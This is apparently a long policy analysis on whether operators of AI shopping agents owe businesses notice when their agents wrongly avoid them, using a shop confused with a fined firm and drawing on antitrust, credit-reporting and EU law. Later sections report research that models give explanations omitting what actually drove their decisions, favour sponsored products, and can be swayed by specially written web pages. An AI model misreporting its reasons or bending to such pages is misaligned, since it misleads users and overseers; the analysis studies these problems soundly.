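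The larger difficulty is that the U.S. Supreme Court later narrowed *Silver*. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers had expelled one of them, Pacific Stationery, without an explanation or hearing. Pacific thought the cooperative objected to its wholesale business, while the cooperative blamed Pacific's failure to report a change of ownership. An appeals court had ruled the expulsion illegal because of the lack of procedure. The Supreme Court reversed, explaining that Silver had been entitled to notice and a hearing only because the Exchange was claiming an exemption from antitrust law. Whether a business receives a hearing doesn't affect whether a boycott against it is legal under that law.

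Courts must therefore look at the effect on competition. The Court asked whether the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something that a competitor needs. In its last year as a member, Pacific received about $10,000 in rebates on sales of about $7.6 million, so it stood to lose roughly 0.13% of its turnover. Northgate loses far more, a tenth of its turnover, but it keeps most of its business, and no operator controls access to its customers as the Exchange controlled access to its members. In 1962 the New York Stock Exchange handled 86% of the dollar volume on the registered US exchanges. Muse handles only about half of agent orders, and agents place only a tiny fraction of all online orders.

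California courts have long required some private bodies to follow a fair procedure before excluding people, and this right does not depend on antitrust law. Professional associations refused membership to an orthodontist named Pinsker after a member told them that he shared patients with a less qualified partner. In 1974 the California Supreme Court held that the associations had to give Pinsker a chance to respond, even if they had a rational ground for refusing him, because membership was a practical necessity for a successful career. His case is close to Northgate's, since the associations acted on a third party's report and Pinsker was not already a member when he applied.

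In *Potvin v. Metropolitan Life Ins. Co.* (2000), the California Supreme Court voted four to three to extend the doctrine to an insurer's list of approved doctors. MetLife had removed Louis Potvin, an obstetrician, from two lists with about 16,000 participants. His contract let either side end it without cause on 30 days' notice. When pressed, MetLife said Potvin had failed its standard on malpractice history, which excluded any doctor with more than two lawsuits or more than $50,000 in payments. Patients had sued Potvin four times. Three had dropped their claims, and the fourth had settled for $713,000. Potvin said other insurers then removed him too, and that he was left with a small fraction of his former patients.

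The majority held that MetLife might have to act in a way that was "both substantively rational and procedurally fair", and that the contract could not remove a doctor's right to such treatment. But the right arises only if the insurer is so powerful that removal significantly impairs an ordinary, competent doctor's ability to practise in the area. Potvin's own loss of income was relevant but not decisive. The Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide whether MetLife had that much power.

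The insurer in *Potvin* stood between doctors and patients much as an agent's operator stands between shops and users. One removal led to others, and an agent's mistake can likewise spread when web pages repeat it and other agents read them. MetLife's standard also counted lawsuits whether or not the patients had won, and a careless agent might count allegations that way too. But a hearing might not have helped Potvin, because the settlement alone exceeded the limit, whereas Northgate's reply would remove the entire reason for avoiding it.

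The comparison fails because agents have less power than insurers. Patients usually have to choose a doctor from their insurer's list, but a parent can buy from Northgate without the agent's approval. The California test also looks at the effect on an ordinary competitor, so Northgate's unusual dependence on agents would not count. An ordinary shop gets so little of its traffic from AI assistants that it would survive if every agent avoided it. The decision concerned only insurers and individual doctors, so Northgate would also need a court to extend it.

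Justice Brown's dissent raises a problem that would remain even if agents became much more powerful. An insurer with a significant share of a regional market couldn't predict whether a court would find it powerful enough to owe a hearing, so it would have to offer hearings to everyone it removed or give up its standards. Brown also asked why doctors deserved a hearing when companies could lay off thousands of textile workers without one. Brown thought the market would punish a business that misjudged which doctors to keep. That last argument is weak when an agent excludes a business silently, because patients may miss a doctor they know, but parents can't punish an agent for hiding a shop they have never heard of.

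### A test of four questions

US law, then, gives Northgate no clear right to an explanation. The moral case is stronger, but it doesn't cover every business that an agent avoids. Four questions help to decide which cases it does cover:

1. Who chose the ground for avoiding the business?
2. Is the ground an accusation?
3. How many purchases does it govern?
4. How much does the business lose?

The first two questions determine whether the business is owed an explanation. If the user chose to avoid the business, none is owed, because users are free to shop elsewhere. None is owed either if the reason for avoiding it isn't an accusation. If the reason is an accusation, and the operator or its agent decided that the business was guilty, the business has a claim to know. The other two questions determine how strong that claim is. When an error affects a handful of purchases, it may be enough for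 the operator to explain if the business asks. When it affects thousands and the loss is serious, the operator should write to the business without being asked, because a business that doesn't know it is being avoided has no reason to ask.

| Question | Northgate Cycles | One parent's boycott | Low ranking on price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the ground? | The agents, which mistook Northgate for another firm | The parent | The user or the operator |
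| Is it an accusation? | Yes, of racial discrimination | Perhaps | No |
| How many purchases does it govern? | 20,000 requests a year | A few | Possibly thousands |
| How much does the business lose? | $300,000 a year, a tenth of its sales | About $250 an order | Possibly more than Northgate |
| Does anyone owe an explanation? | Yes, without waiting for a request | No | No |

Northgate's claim holds even if every parent had told the agent to avoid shops that discriminate, because none of them had named Northgate. It would also hold against a single operator with half of the agent trade, whose share of the loss would be $150,000 a year. The loss is much smaller than the one *Potvin* requires, but a smaller loss can justify what Northgate is asking for, because a letter that states the ground costs less than the hearing Potvin wanted. If agents brought in only 1% of Northgate's sales, it would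 lose $15,000 a year in sales from the mistake, and an honest answer on request might be enough.

A parent who decides never to use a shop again owes it no explanation, even if the parent is mistaken about what the shop did. The same is true if 10,000 parents name the shop in a campaign, since each of them chose the target. But they do owe an explanation if the campaign gives them only a general rule, such as "avoid firms that mistreat workers", and their agents decide which firms break it.

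Under the test, a shop ranked low on price has no claim to an explanation, even though the ranking can do more damage than a false accusation. The owner can see the price and lower it. If the agent misread $249 as $2,490, the error is a technical fault, and the operator would be wise to report it for the sake of both its users and the shop.

The test works least well for a preference that a model learned in training. The operator may be unable to tell whether the model learned an accusation or simply favours better-known shops, in which case it can't answer the second question. It could then truthfully tell Northgate only that its agent disfavours the name for a reason it can't identify.

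## Who should give notice and hear the complaint

Northgate could ask five parties for an explanation: the parent, the operator, the model developer, the newspaper that reported the fine, and the marketplace or payment network that handles sales. Most of them know only part of what happened. The newspaper, for example, could add a clarifying line to its report, but it doesn't know that agents are misreading the report.

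### What each party knows and can change

The parent knows what they asked for but may never have heard of Northgate. They could delete a note from their agent's memory, which would bring back one household's business, but Northgate has no way to find them. Even an agent that visits a shop's site is hard to trace to the company behind it, because it currently presents its user's credentials and the shop takes it for the user (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026). Their paper, *Designing Loyalty*, recommends digital identifiers that would let a merchant verify which company controls an agent. Northgate could then write to the right operator if the agent had visited its site.

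The operator holds the records of its agent's sessions and can change stored notes and the block list for all its users. Its name is public, so Northgate can write to it without knowing which sessions went wrong.

The operator's interests are mixed, though. It wants its agent to find good bicycles, but a complaints desk costs money and a rival shop may be paying for promotion. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, describe a study in which models whose operator had advertising incentives recommended sponsored products over identical alternatives most of the time, even at double the price. An operator with such a sponsor might be slow to bring Northgate back. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes that developers keep records of the basis for decisions that affect users, in a form that outsiders can review. These records could also show why an agent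 dropped a shop.

The model developer can make the model less likely to confuse firms with similar names, which would help every operator that uses it. But the developer can't remove a shop from another company's block list, and Northgate may not know whose model the agent runs on.

The newspaper knows how it established the facts and can amend its own page. But it gains little from amending an accurate report, and Northgate can approach it only after learning which report the agents read.

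Payment companies hold good evidence about purchases. *The Next AI Frontier*, an article by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a Google standard that keeps one signed record of the user's instructions and another of the basket. The first could show whether the user had asked for a particular merchant. But when the parent's agent buys elsewhere, the payment company sees only the shop that got the order. A marketplace may know which listings an agent opened, but only on its own site. Both can provide a merchant's verified identity, which would help to tell the two firms apart.

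The operator is therefore the natural party to give notice. It is less clear whether it should also settle the dispute, and credit reporting law offers a way to separate the two jobs.

### How credit reporting divides the work

Suppose a card company tells a credit bureau that a customer missed payments, and a bank refuses the customer a loan after reading the bureau's report. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the card company is the furnisher of the data, the bureau is the consumer reporting agency and the bank is the user of the report.

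The U.S. Code (2022) requires the bank to notify the customer, name the bureau, and state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. The bank must also tell the customer about the right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. It doesn't have to find out whether the report was correct.

The customer can dispute the item with the bureau, which passes the dispute on to the card company. According to guidance for furnishers from the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, the card company must investigate and send any correction to every bureau that received the mistake. One complaint can therefore correct files at bureaus the customer has never heard of. If the card company doesn't respond in time, the bureau must delete the disputed item.

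Northgate can't use this law. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that it covers small businesses only in limited cases, and the FTC confirms that no corresponding federal law sets out how a business can challenge its credit report. According to the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, many small businesses don't know that companies collect and sell information about them. The FTC can still act against a single company, but the resulting order binds only that company. JD Supra describes a proposed order that would require one provider of business credit reports to delete or reinvestigate items that a business disputes, and to tell the business the result.

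The three roles can still be a model for agents. The newspaper would be the furnisher, and the operator's retrieval and memory systems, which gather information about shops, would be the bureau. The agent that drops Northgate would be the bank, so its operator would have to tell the shop what the agent relied on. The operator would also pass the dispute to the newspaper.

Another part of the statute covers information that comes from someone other than a credit bureau, as most web pages do. If a lender refuses someone consumer credit because of such information, it must tell the applicant that they may ask for the reason, and if they ask in writing, it must disclose the nature of the information. The lender has no further duty under that provision, so an operator with the same duty would have to give Northgate an answer but wouldn't have to pass its complaint to anyone.

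### Where agents don't fit the credit model

The agent's operator may supply the information, keep the file and make the decision. This happens when an agent rejects Northgate because of a summary it once saved in memory. If Northgate disputes the summary, one of the operator's teams passes the complaint to another. Deleting items that the furnisher fails to defend doesn't protect Northgate here, because the operator is also the furnisher and can always respond to its own inquiry.

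A model may also combine sources into a claim that none of them made, as it did when it attributed the other firm's fine to Northgate. If the operator forwards Northgate's complaint to the newspaper, the editor will correctly reply that the report is accurate, and a careless operator will take that as confirmation that Northgate was fined.

To reduce mistaken identity in credit reporting, the FTC advises furnishers to ensure that information concerns the right person and to include identifiers such as a date of birth. News reports rarely give a company's registration number. Even in credit reporting, a furnisher need not investigate a complaint sent directly to it about a person's identifying details or about public records, and Northgate's complaint involves both. The company whose system linked the name to the fine should therefore be responsible for the result, as if it had furnished the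 claim itself. For Northgate, that is the operator, with the developer's help if the model's handling of names is at fault.

An agent built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may have no operator for a business to write to. A parent could run one at home with no company watching the sessions. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner released in June, would treat this parent as the provider of their own agent. If every provider had to notify the businesses its agent avoids, parents would have to write to shops about their private purchases. The model's developer can't help much either, because it can't see the sessions or recall downloaded copies. Northgate can reach such agents only through the pages and records they consult.

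### Loyalty and confidence

Someone who acts for another person normally owes that person loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find an item for less than $500. The agent finds offers at $425 and $450 but picks the $450 one because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Software can't owe a legal duty, and Genasci Smith and colleagues think courts are unlikely to impose a duty of loyalty on developers and operators. They therefore want legislation to impose it.

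An agent loyal to the parent has no reason to protect Northgate's revenue. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that an assistant working for buyers should not favour any merchant, and that brands wanting a salesperson need a separate agent with access to verified facts. Northgate therefore can't expect the parent's agent to promote its bicycles, but correcting a mistake about the shop also serves the parent. Loyalty to the parent would also forbid an operator to leave Northgate out as a favour to a rival that pays the operator.

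The harder question is whether telling Northgate would betray the parent's confidence. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues that a fiduciary agent, one bound to act in its user's interest, would give third parties no information without the user's explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances. Warner's bill, pending in the Senate commerce committee (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), also restricts the sharing of user data, which the June draft defines as information linked, or reasonably linkable, to a specific person.

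A letter telling Northgate that agents confuse it with another firm need not reveal users' identities or instructions, but a careless one could. If only one family in a small town asked for a child's geared bicycle last Tuesday, and the owner of Northgate knows them, a letter giving the date and product could reveal that they rejected the shop, and perhaps that they told their agent to avoid firms that discriminate. The operator should wait until the mistake has affected many users before writing, and leave their instructions out of the letter.

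Searching users' sessions for the mistake is also a use of their data, even if the letter reveals nothing. Genasci Smith and colleagues would require informed consent for any use beyond carrying out the user's instructions. They compare such use to a lawyer trading stocks on a client's information, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. Under the U.S. Senate draft, consent would not be enough, because users could not waive the agent's duties. The operator would have to argue that looking for errors is reasonably necessary to the service. That argument is plausible, since the draft also requires the care of an ordinarily prudent person. But the operator can avoid much of the problem by testing its agent with invented requests on its own accounts. If the agent makes the same mistake in those tests, the operator can write to Northgate without using any customer's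 data.

The draft would require a platform with more than 50 million US customers to give reasons if it refused an agent on privacy or security grounds, and the agent's provider could appeal to the FTC. It provides nothing similar for a shop that an agent refuses. Its complaints procedure is open only to users, large platforms and agents, so small shops such as Northgate could not use it.

### Three ways to allocate the duties

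The simplest arrangement makes the operator alone responsible for notice and complaints. Northgate deals with one company, and few people see the allegation. This works well for a block list, which the operator controls completely. But it leaves mistakes in place elsewhere, and Northgate has to start again with each operator.

Under a second arrangement, the operator still gives notice and receives the complaint, but it must also pass the dispute to the source, as in credit reporting. This could correct a false story for every agent that reads it. However, a news site or an anonymous reviewer might not reply, and deleting every claim whose author stays silent would let dishonest shops remove true reports. The duty also needs to be wider than in credit reporting, so that if the error arose in the model, as Northgate's did, the operator passes the dispute to the developer instead.

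A shared industry registry would let a business complain once and reach every operator that uses it. But the merchant registries run by card networks show that a listing can be hard to escape. As Stripe's *Terminated merchant files* explains, banks that handle card payments for merchants must check applicants against databases run by Mastercard and Visa, and must report merchants they drop for fraud, severe rule-breaking or too many disputed payments. A listing lasts five years, and most payment processors automatically reject anyone listed. Only the bank that made the listing can have it corrected.

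Mastercard (2026) divides responsibility much as credit reporting law does. It stores the entries and makes them available, while the banks answer for their accuracy. According to The Green Sheet's *Mastercard Alert to Control High Risk Merchants (MATCH) Pro* (2025), banks had no duty to reply to merchants who disputed a listing until a recent rule change. They must now respond within 30 days, and must tell the merchant the reason code. The Green Sheet also describes a merchant whose bank listed it for "fraud" after a public controversy, although there had been no fraud. The bank eventually withdrew the listing. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), the network may flag a merchant as under investigation before reaching a finding.

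A registry for agents should therefore hold corrections rather than accusations. Northgate's entry would give its company registration and state that the fine concerned another firm. An operator would look up only claims that its agent had already found, to avoid spreading the allegation. Agents that people run at home could use the registry in the same way. Someone would have to check the entries, since a dishonest firm could file a false correction. A shared list of shops to avoid would also carry a legal risk that a registry of corrections largely avoids, because operators that agreed to obey the list would be acting jointly, as the stock exchange's members did when they cut off Silver.

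### Three operators with the same model

Suppose three operators, A, B and C, account for 50%, 30% and 20% of Northgate's agent sales. All three use a model from a fourth company, and all their agents confuse the two firms. The mistake costs Northgate $3,750 a month in profit through A, $2,250 through B and $1,500 through C. Even through C, Northgate loses $60,000 a year in sales, 2% of its turnover, so each operator that finds the mistake should write to Northgate without waiting for a complaint.

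The table uses invented but plausible times to show the effects of delay. If each operator deals only with its own agent, Northgate complains to A first and has to discover the problem at B and C later. If A also passes the dispute to the developer, the developer can alert B and C. With a registry of corrections, the correction reaches all three operators at once.

| Allocation | A corrects after | B corrects after | C corrects after | Profit lost meanwhile |
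|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | $19,500 |
| Operator first, then passes the dispute on | 1 month | 2 months | 2 months | $11,250 |
| Shared registry of corrections | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month | $7,500 |

The registry costs Northgate least here, but only if it exists, all three operators use it and its entries are right. A registry of accusations could do far more harm than the original mistake. If A alone had confused the firms but B and C relied on its listing, Northgate's loss would double from $3,750 to $7,500 a month. Over the five years that a card network's listing lasts, the loss would total $450,000.

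For now, the operator should give notice and hear the complaint first, then pass the dispute to whoever introduced the error. This arrangement needs no new institution, and the developer already knows which companies pay to use its model. A would send the developer the mistaken claim and Northgate's evidence, but no user data. B and C would still have to check their own agents, which may fetch different pages and could keep the error in saved notes even after the developer changes the model.

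## What the notice should say

An operator that has found the mistake about Northgate still has to decide when to write to the shop, whether to do so privately and how much to reveal. It also has to find out why its agent dropped Northgate, and it can't rely on the agent's own explanation.

### What triggers a notice

If each avoidance triggered a notice, Northgate would receive about 23 a week, all concerning the same fine. The owner would soon stop opening them and might then miss one about a different allegation.

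A standing rule is a better trigger for notice. When an operator adds a shop to its block list, that one decision affects every later request, so one letter is enough. But Northgate isn't on a block list. Agents keep finding the same reports and making the same mistake, without anyone at the operator deciding to avoid the shop.

To catch repeated mistakes of this kind, an operator can set a threshold of lost selections. Let $N$ be the number of comparable requests its agent handles, $p_0$ the rate at which the agent picks the shop without the allegation in view, and $p_1$ the rate with it. The number of lost selections is then

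$$L = N(p_0 - p_1).$$

Operator A, which has half of Northgate's agent trade, handles about 192 such requests a week. The share in which it selects Northgate falls from 12% to 6%, so Northgate loses 11 or 12 orders a week through A. With a threshold of 25 lost orders, A would have to write to Northgate after a little over two weeks. Operator C, with a fifth of the trade, would have to write after five or six weeks. Each would send one letter per allegation, and a second only if the allegation or its effect changed. An operator can't measure these rates for every shop, but it can for those whose names often appear beside an allegation in its own test runs.

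Any threshold leaves out very small businesses. A shop with 200 comparable requests a year would lose 12 orders a year to the same mistake and take two years to reach 25.

### Sent, published or given on request

Small shops could still ask for reasons. US lenders already work this way with larger firms. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action Notice Requirements for Business Credit Applicants*, a lender that refuses a loan to a business with more than $1 million in revenue must tell the business, but has to give written reasons only if the business asks for them in writing within 60 days. Northgate, with sales of $3 million, would come under this rule if it applied for a loan.

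The rule works for loans because applicants know they applied for one. A shop usually doesn't know that agents are avoiding it, so the operator should notify it without being asked, unless the case falls below the threshold. Before answering a request, the operator should check that the person asking acts for the business, because rivals could otherwise use requests to collect accusations against it.

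Publishing the notice would be worse than sending it to the owner. The owner might never see a published notice, and it would put a false accusation of racism on one more web page for agents to read. An operator can instead publish its general rules and the number of businesses its agent avoids because of allegations, without naming them.

One letter can also cover several operators. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the US rule on credit refusals, allows a third party to notify an applicant on behalf of several lenders in one notice if it makes clear which reasons belong to which lender. If operators A, B and C all use the same developer's model, the developer could write to Northgate on behalf of all three in the same way.

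### Before or after the avoidance

When an agent finds an allegation against a shop during a request, notice has to come afterwards, because a parent who wants a bicycle today can't wait two weeks for the shop to answer. An operator that is considering a block list has more time and could notify businesses before it acts, much as the UK has set advance-notice periods for Google.

A dishonest shop could use advance warning to take more orders before the block begins or to reopen under another name. Suppose operator A suspects that Northgate takes customers' money and ships nothing. At its normal selection rate, Northgate would receive about 46 orders worth $11,500 through A in two weeks. If the suspicion is right, waiting two weeks costs customers that amount. If it is wrong, blocking the shop at once costs Northgate its 30% margin on those orders, about $3,500. Blocking at once therefore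 has the lower expected cost if the chance of fraud is above 23% (0.3 divided by 1.3). This calculation ignores refunds and the harm to Northgate's reputation.

An old fine for discrimination is less urgent. If the allegation is true, some customers might face discrimination during the two weeks, but the fine is already public and they would not lose their money. The operator should normally hear from the shop before adding it to a list because of the fine.

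### Two legal models

US credit law and the EU's rules for online platforms both require a company to explain an adverse decision. Neither applies to Northgate's case, but together they cover most of what a good notice needs.

| | US adverse action notice | EU statement of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the lender did, such as refusing a loan | What the service restricted and, where relevant, where and for how long |
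| Ground | The specific principal reasons, or how to obtain them | The law or contract term at issue, and why the content breaks it |
| Evidence | The credit bureau that supplied a report, and any credit score used | The facts relied on and, where relevant, whether someone complained |
| Automation | No separate disclosure | Whether automated tools found the content or made the decision |
| What to do next | How to reach the lender, its regulator and any credit bureau | How to complain to the service, an outside dispute body or a court |
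| Timing | Within 30 days of a complete consumer application | No later than the start of the restriction |

Congress created the US duty in 1976. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces it to the theory that lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. The duty also helps applicants dispute errors or improve their record before they apply again.

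*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that a lender can't satisfy the duty by citing "internal standards or policies" or a failed credit score. The reasons must match the factors the lender actually used, even if they look odd to the applicant. The CFPB gives the age of a car as an example. If a single fact leads to automatic refusal, the lender must name it. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 202* reproduces the government's sample forms, but a lender can't just tick the closest reason on the form if it used a different one. In 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on applying these rules to complex algorithms, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty survives and that a 2026 rule left it in place.

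However, a lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may give "length of residence" as the reason without adding that the residence was too short. An operator that followed this rule could give Northgate "regulatory history" as the reason. This would accurately describe what the agent considered, but the owner, whose shop has no such history, would not know what to dispute.

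Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) would help more. It applies to hosting services, which store material that their users supply. A service that restricts such material as illegal or contrary to its terms must send the user a statement of reasons if it has their electronic contact details. The duty covers demotion as well as removal, and the preamble mentions "shadow banning", in which the user doesn't know about the restriction. The statement must be specific enough to make the complaint procedures usable, so a seller whose listing a marketplace has demoted can learn which facts the marketplace relied on and answer them.

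Northgate couldn't invoke Article 17 against agents that avoid it because of a newspaper report, since they aren't objecting to anything Northgate supplied. But a notice that set out the facts behind the decision would include the report and the other firm's name, and the owner would see the mistake at once. The operator should therefore give the facts, as in Europe, and make sure they are the ones its agent actually used, as in the United States.

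### How much to reveal

The facts in a notice can reveal who supplied them. Under Article 17, a service names a complainant only where strictly necessary. But another EU rule gives businesses a right to inspect a third party's complaint in some cases. Northgate's case is easy because the source is a public newspaper.

Suppose instead that a former mechanic writes privately to an operator, alleging that a shop sells stolen bicycles. The shop can't answer a notice that leaves out the dates and models, but including them may let the owner guess who complained. The operator should ask the mechanic what it may disclose. If the mechanic refuses and the shop can't answer without those details, the operator should look for other evidence before having its agent avoid the shop because of the complaint. To protect shoppers as well, the notice should give only monthly totals.

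A notice might also help dishonest firms manipulate agents, which some sellers already have reason to try. Buecheler and colleagues cite research in which specially written web pages made AI search assistants promote one seller and discredit its competitors. As more sellers did this, the assistants recommended all the products less often. An operator therefore has good reason not to disclose how much weight its agent gives each website or which signs of fraud its software looks for. Article 17 likewise does not require a service to explain its decisions about deceptive, high-volume commercial content.

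The allegation itself is much less useful to a dishonest firm. If the firm learns that agents have read a true report of a fine, it still can't change the fact that it was fined. It could try to bury the report under favourable pages, but it doesn't need a notice to do that, because it could find out about the report by asking an agent what the agent knows about it.

### Why an agent's own explanation may be wrong

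Language models explain their decisions fluently, but experiments in 2025 and 2026 found that these explanations often leave out what changed the decision. Asking the agent why it dropped Northgate would therefore be an unreliable way to fill in the reason, though it would be the easiest.

A common way to test whether a model explains its answers accurately is to ask it a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change, and an accurate explanation would mention it. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates of mentioning the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

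Young also counted words that acknowledged the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, but in only 28.6% of the answers. An operator that copied only its agent's final answer into a notice could therefore leave out a reason that the model had written down. Models that don't reason at length before answering write down such reasons less often. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), when a professor's opinion swayed a model's answer, three reasoning models mentioned the opinion 47% to 68% of the time, while the best of the other models did so 13% of the time.

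Models also omit reasons when they make decisions about people, a task closer to choosing a shop than answering exam questions is. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in the applicant's religion. The model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision changed. In one pair, it described the same debt-to-income ratio as too high in one application and acceptable in the other. A notice repeating this explanation would have told the rejected applicant to borrow less, although debt had not made the difference.

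Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, asked eight models to match clients with financial advisers and name the three facts that mattered most, then changed one fact at a time. In 57.6% of responses, a fact the model had not named affected the choice more than the weakest of the three it had named. The explanations were still informative, since changing the fact a model ranked first altered its choice about 73% of the time.

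The closest experiment to Northgate's situation is more encouraging. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, tested 17 models in more than 80,000 shopping trials, varying prices, ratings, order and sales phrases. The features agents mentioned in their notes broadly matched those that had influenced their choices. But the researchers used another model to read the notes, and they consider their experiments better evidence than the notes. An agent's explanation can suggest where to look, but the operator should test it before repeating it to a business.

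### Building the notice on records

The operator can begin by listing the pages its agent fetched, the policies then in force and the memory entries the agent consulted. It needs to distinguish pages the agent opened from pages that only appeared in search results. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents used a chemistry simulator that produced very long reports. When they received a table of contents instead of the full text, they often never opened the report. An agent could likewise see a headline about the fine without reading the firm's name below it.

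The operator should save a dated copy of each page, because the original may change before Northgate replies. *Pramana* (2026) proposes a system that would link each reason in a credit notice to a recorded claim that software could recheck. Such a record would show where a reason came from, but not how much it affected the decision. The operator can find that out only by running the request again without the reports, as in Northgate's audit, and comparing the selection rates.

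Removing one item at a time can mislead. If the operator had also put Northgate on its block list because of the fine, the agent would avoid the shop with or without the reports, and the test would suggest that the reports had no effect. Shanklin and colleagues describe the same problem in credit scoring, where either of two facts can be enough for a penalty. Correcting just one then changes nothing, so testing each fact separately identifies neither as a cause. The operator should therefore also try removing the possible causes together.

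The notice should list every ground that would be enough by itself for avoiding the business. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) gives the example of a family refused public housing because it has too many assets and already owns a home. Either fact rules the family out, but the model's explanation mentioned only the assets, so if the family reduced them and reapplied, it would be refused again. Arunkumar V tested 20 models on refusals of this kind. In 37% of cases where the explanation fully stated at least one true reason, the applicant still couldn't succeed by changing only what the explanation mentioned.

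Ranking the reasons can also hide an error. Shanklin and colleagues examine a method, developed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that divides an applicant's excess risk score among its causes. In their example, late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points, but neither adds any alone, so the method assigns 2 to each. A notice with room for two reasons would name the late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either of the other two would remove all 4 points. If the lender had recorded an applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give them no reason to check it.

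The CFPB considers a list of more than four reasons unlikely to help an applicant. An operator can keep the list short by counting allegations instead of pages, so that ten copies of the report about the fine count as one ground. The notice should also link to the main source. In the experiments in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who checked a model's verdicts on factual claims relied mainly on the evidence and used the model's explanations as a supplement.

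### A draft notice to Northgate

Operator A could send the following letter, in which the newspaper, names and dates are invented. The figures come from test requests on A's own accounts, so the letter reveals nothing about any shopper.

A notice to the owner of Northgate Cycles, dated 1 December 2026, might read: "Our shopping agent is recommending your shop less often because of a claim that your company paid a fine for refusing customers because of their race. We have not confirmed that the claim is about you. The *Harbour Gazette* reported the fine on 12 March 2024 and named 'Northgate Cycle Company'. We enclose a copy of the report and a link. Our agent first connected the report with your shop in a test on 2 November 2026 and was still doing so yesterday. In our tests, the agent chose your shop for 6% of suitable requests when it could read the report and 12% when it could not. We estimate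 that you lost about 50 orders through our agent in November. Some test accounts also saved the claim in memory, so customers' agents may have done the same. We found no other allegation that affects your shop, and you are not on our block list. You can reply by writing to disputes@operator-a.example and quoting reference NC-1042. If you are not the company in the report, your company registration should be enough to show this. You do not need an account or a lawyer, and there is no deadline."

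## Investigating a business's reply

Northgate's owner can answer operator A's letter in an afternoon by sending a copy of the company registration. A then has the harder job of investigating the reply. It could compare the registration with the official record of the fine and see that they concern different companies. Or it could ask the newspaper whether its report was accurate, and keep the claim if the newspaper says it was. US credit bureaus have had to investigate disputes since the early 1970s, and they have often done so by asking the source of the disputed information to confirm it.

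### What credit bureaus must do

*Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, a section of the U.S. Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a credit bureau to delete an item that a consumer disputes or investigate it free of charge within 30 days. The bureau gets up to 15 more days if the consumer sends relevant information during that time, unless it has already found the item to be wrong or unverifiable. Within five business days of receiving the dispute, the bureau must notify the furnisher that supplied the item and pass on all relevant information from the consumer. It must also consider that information itself. The bureau may drop a dispute that it reasonably considers frivolous, but it must give its reasons and say what information it would need to investigate.

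The bureau must promptly delete or amend the item if it is wrong or incomplete, or if the bureau can't verify it. The consumer therefore doesn't have to prove the item is false. Someone who denies a debt should win the dispute if nobody can show that the debt exists.

The bureau must report the result within five business days of finishing. If the consumer asks how it reached its decision, the bureau must describe the procedure and name any furnisher it contacted. It may restore a deleted item only if the furnisher certifies that the item is complete and accurate, and it must then tell the consumer.

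### How often disputes succeed

The best test of this procedure is an old one, the FTC's 2012 study, in which 1,001 randomly selected consumers went through their credit reports with a researcher who helped them look for errors. According to the FTC's *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015), 262 of them found at least one error that might affect their credit standing. After they disputed these errors, 206 (79%) had at least one report changed. Credit scores changed for 129 people, and 52 moved into a better risk tier, which might have got them a cheaper car loan.

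A year later, the FTC obtained new reports for 202 of the 206 people to check whether the corrections had lasted. A deleted item had returned for only two of them. The FTC also interviewed 121 people whose disputes had left at least one item unchanged. Of these, 84 still thought the bureau was wrong, and half of those 84 planned to give up. Forty-nine of the 121 said the bureau had never told them it was keeping the item.

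The study can't show how often bureaus reach the right answer, because an error counted as confirmed whenever a bureau changed the report. A bureau may delete a real debt because the lender didn't reply, or keep a false one because the lender repeated the claim. The participants also had expert help. The Senate Commerce Committee found that, in ordinary disputes, the three largest bureaus changed or deleted almost 55% of the about 224 million items consumers disputed between 2014 and 2016.

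There is no comparable current figure, because the results of disputes filed directly with the bureaus aren't public. The nearest substitute is complaints to the CFPB, which mostly come from people who say they have already tried to resolve the problem with the company. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit reporting in 2025. Companies closed 40% of those they received with some relief other than money, such as correcting a report, and 51% with only an explanation.

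These averages combine bureaus with very different rates. ProPublica (2026) found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1% in 2025. TransUnion's rate fell by about half between the summer and October of 2025, while Equifax's showed no similar decline. Equifax had agreed in January 2025 to a CFPB order to improve how it handles disputes, just before the CFPB's new leaders halted most of the agency's enforcement.

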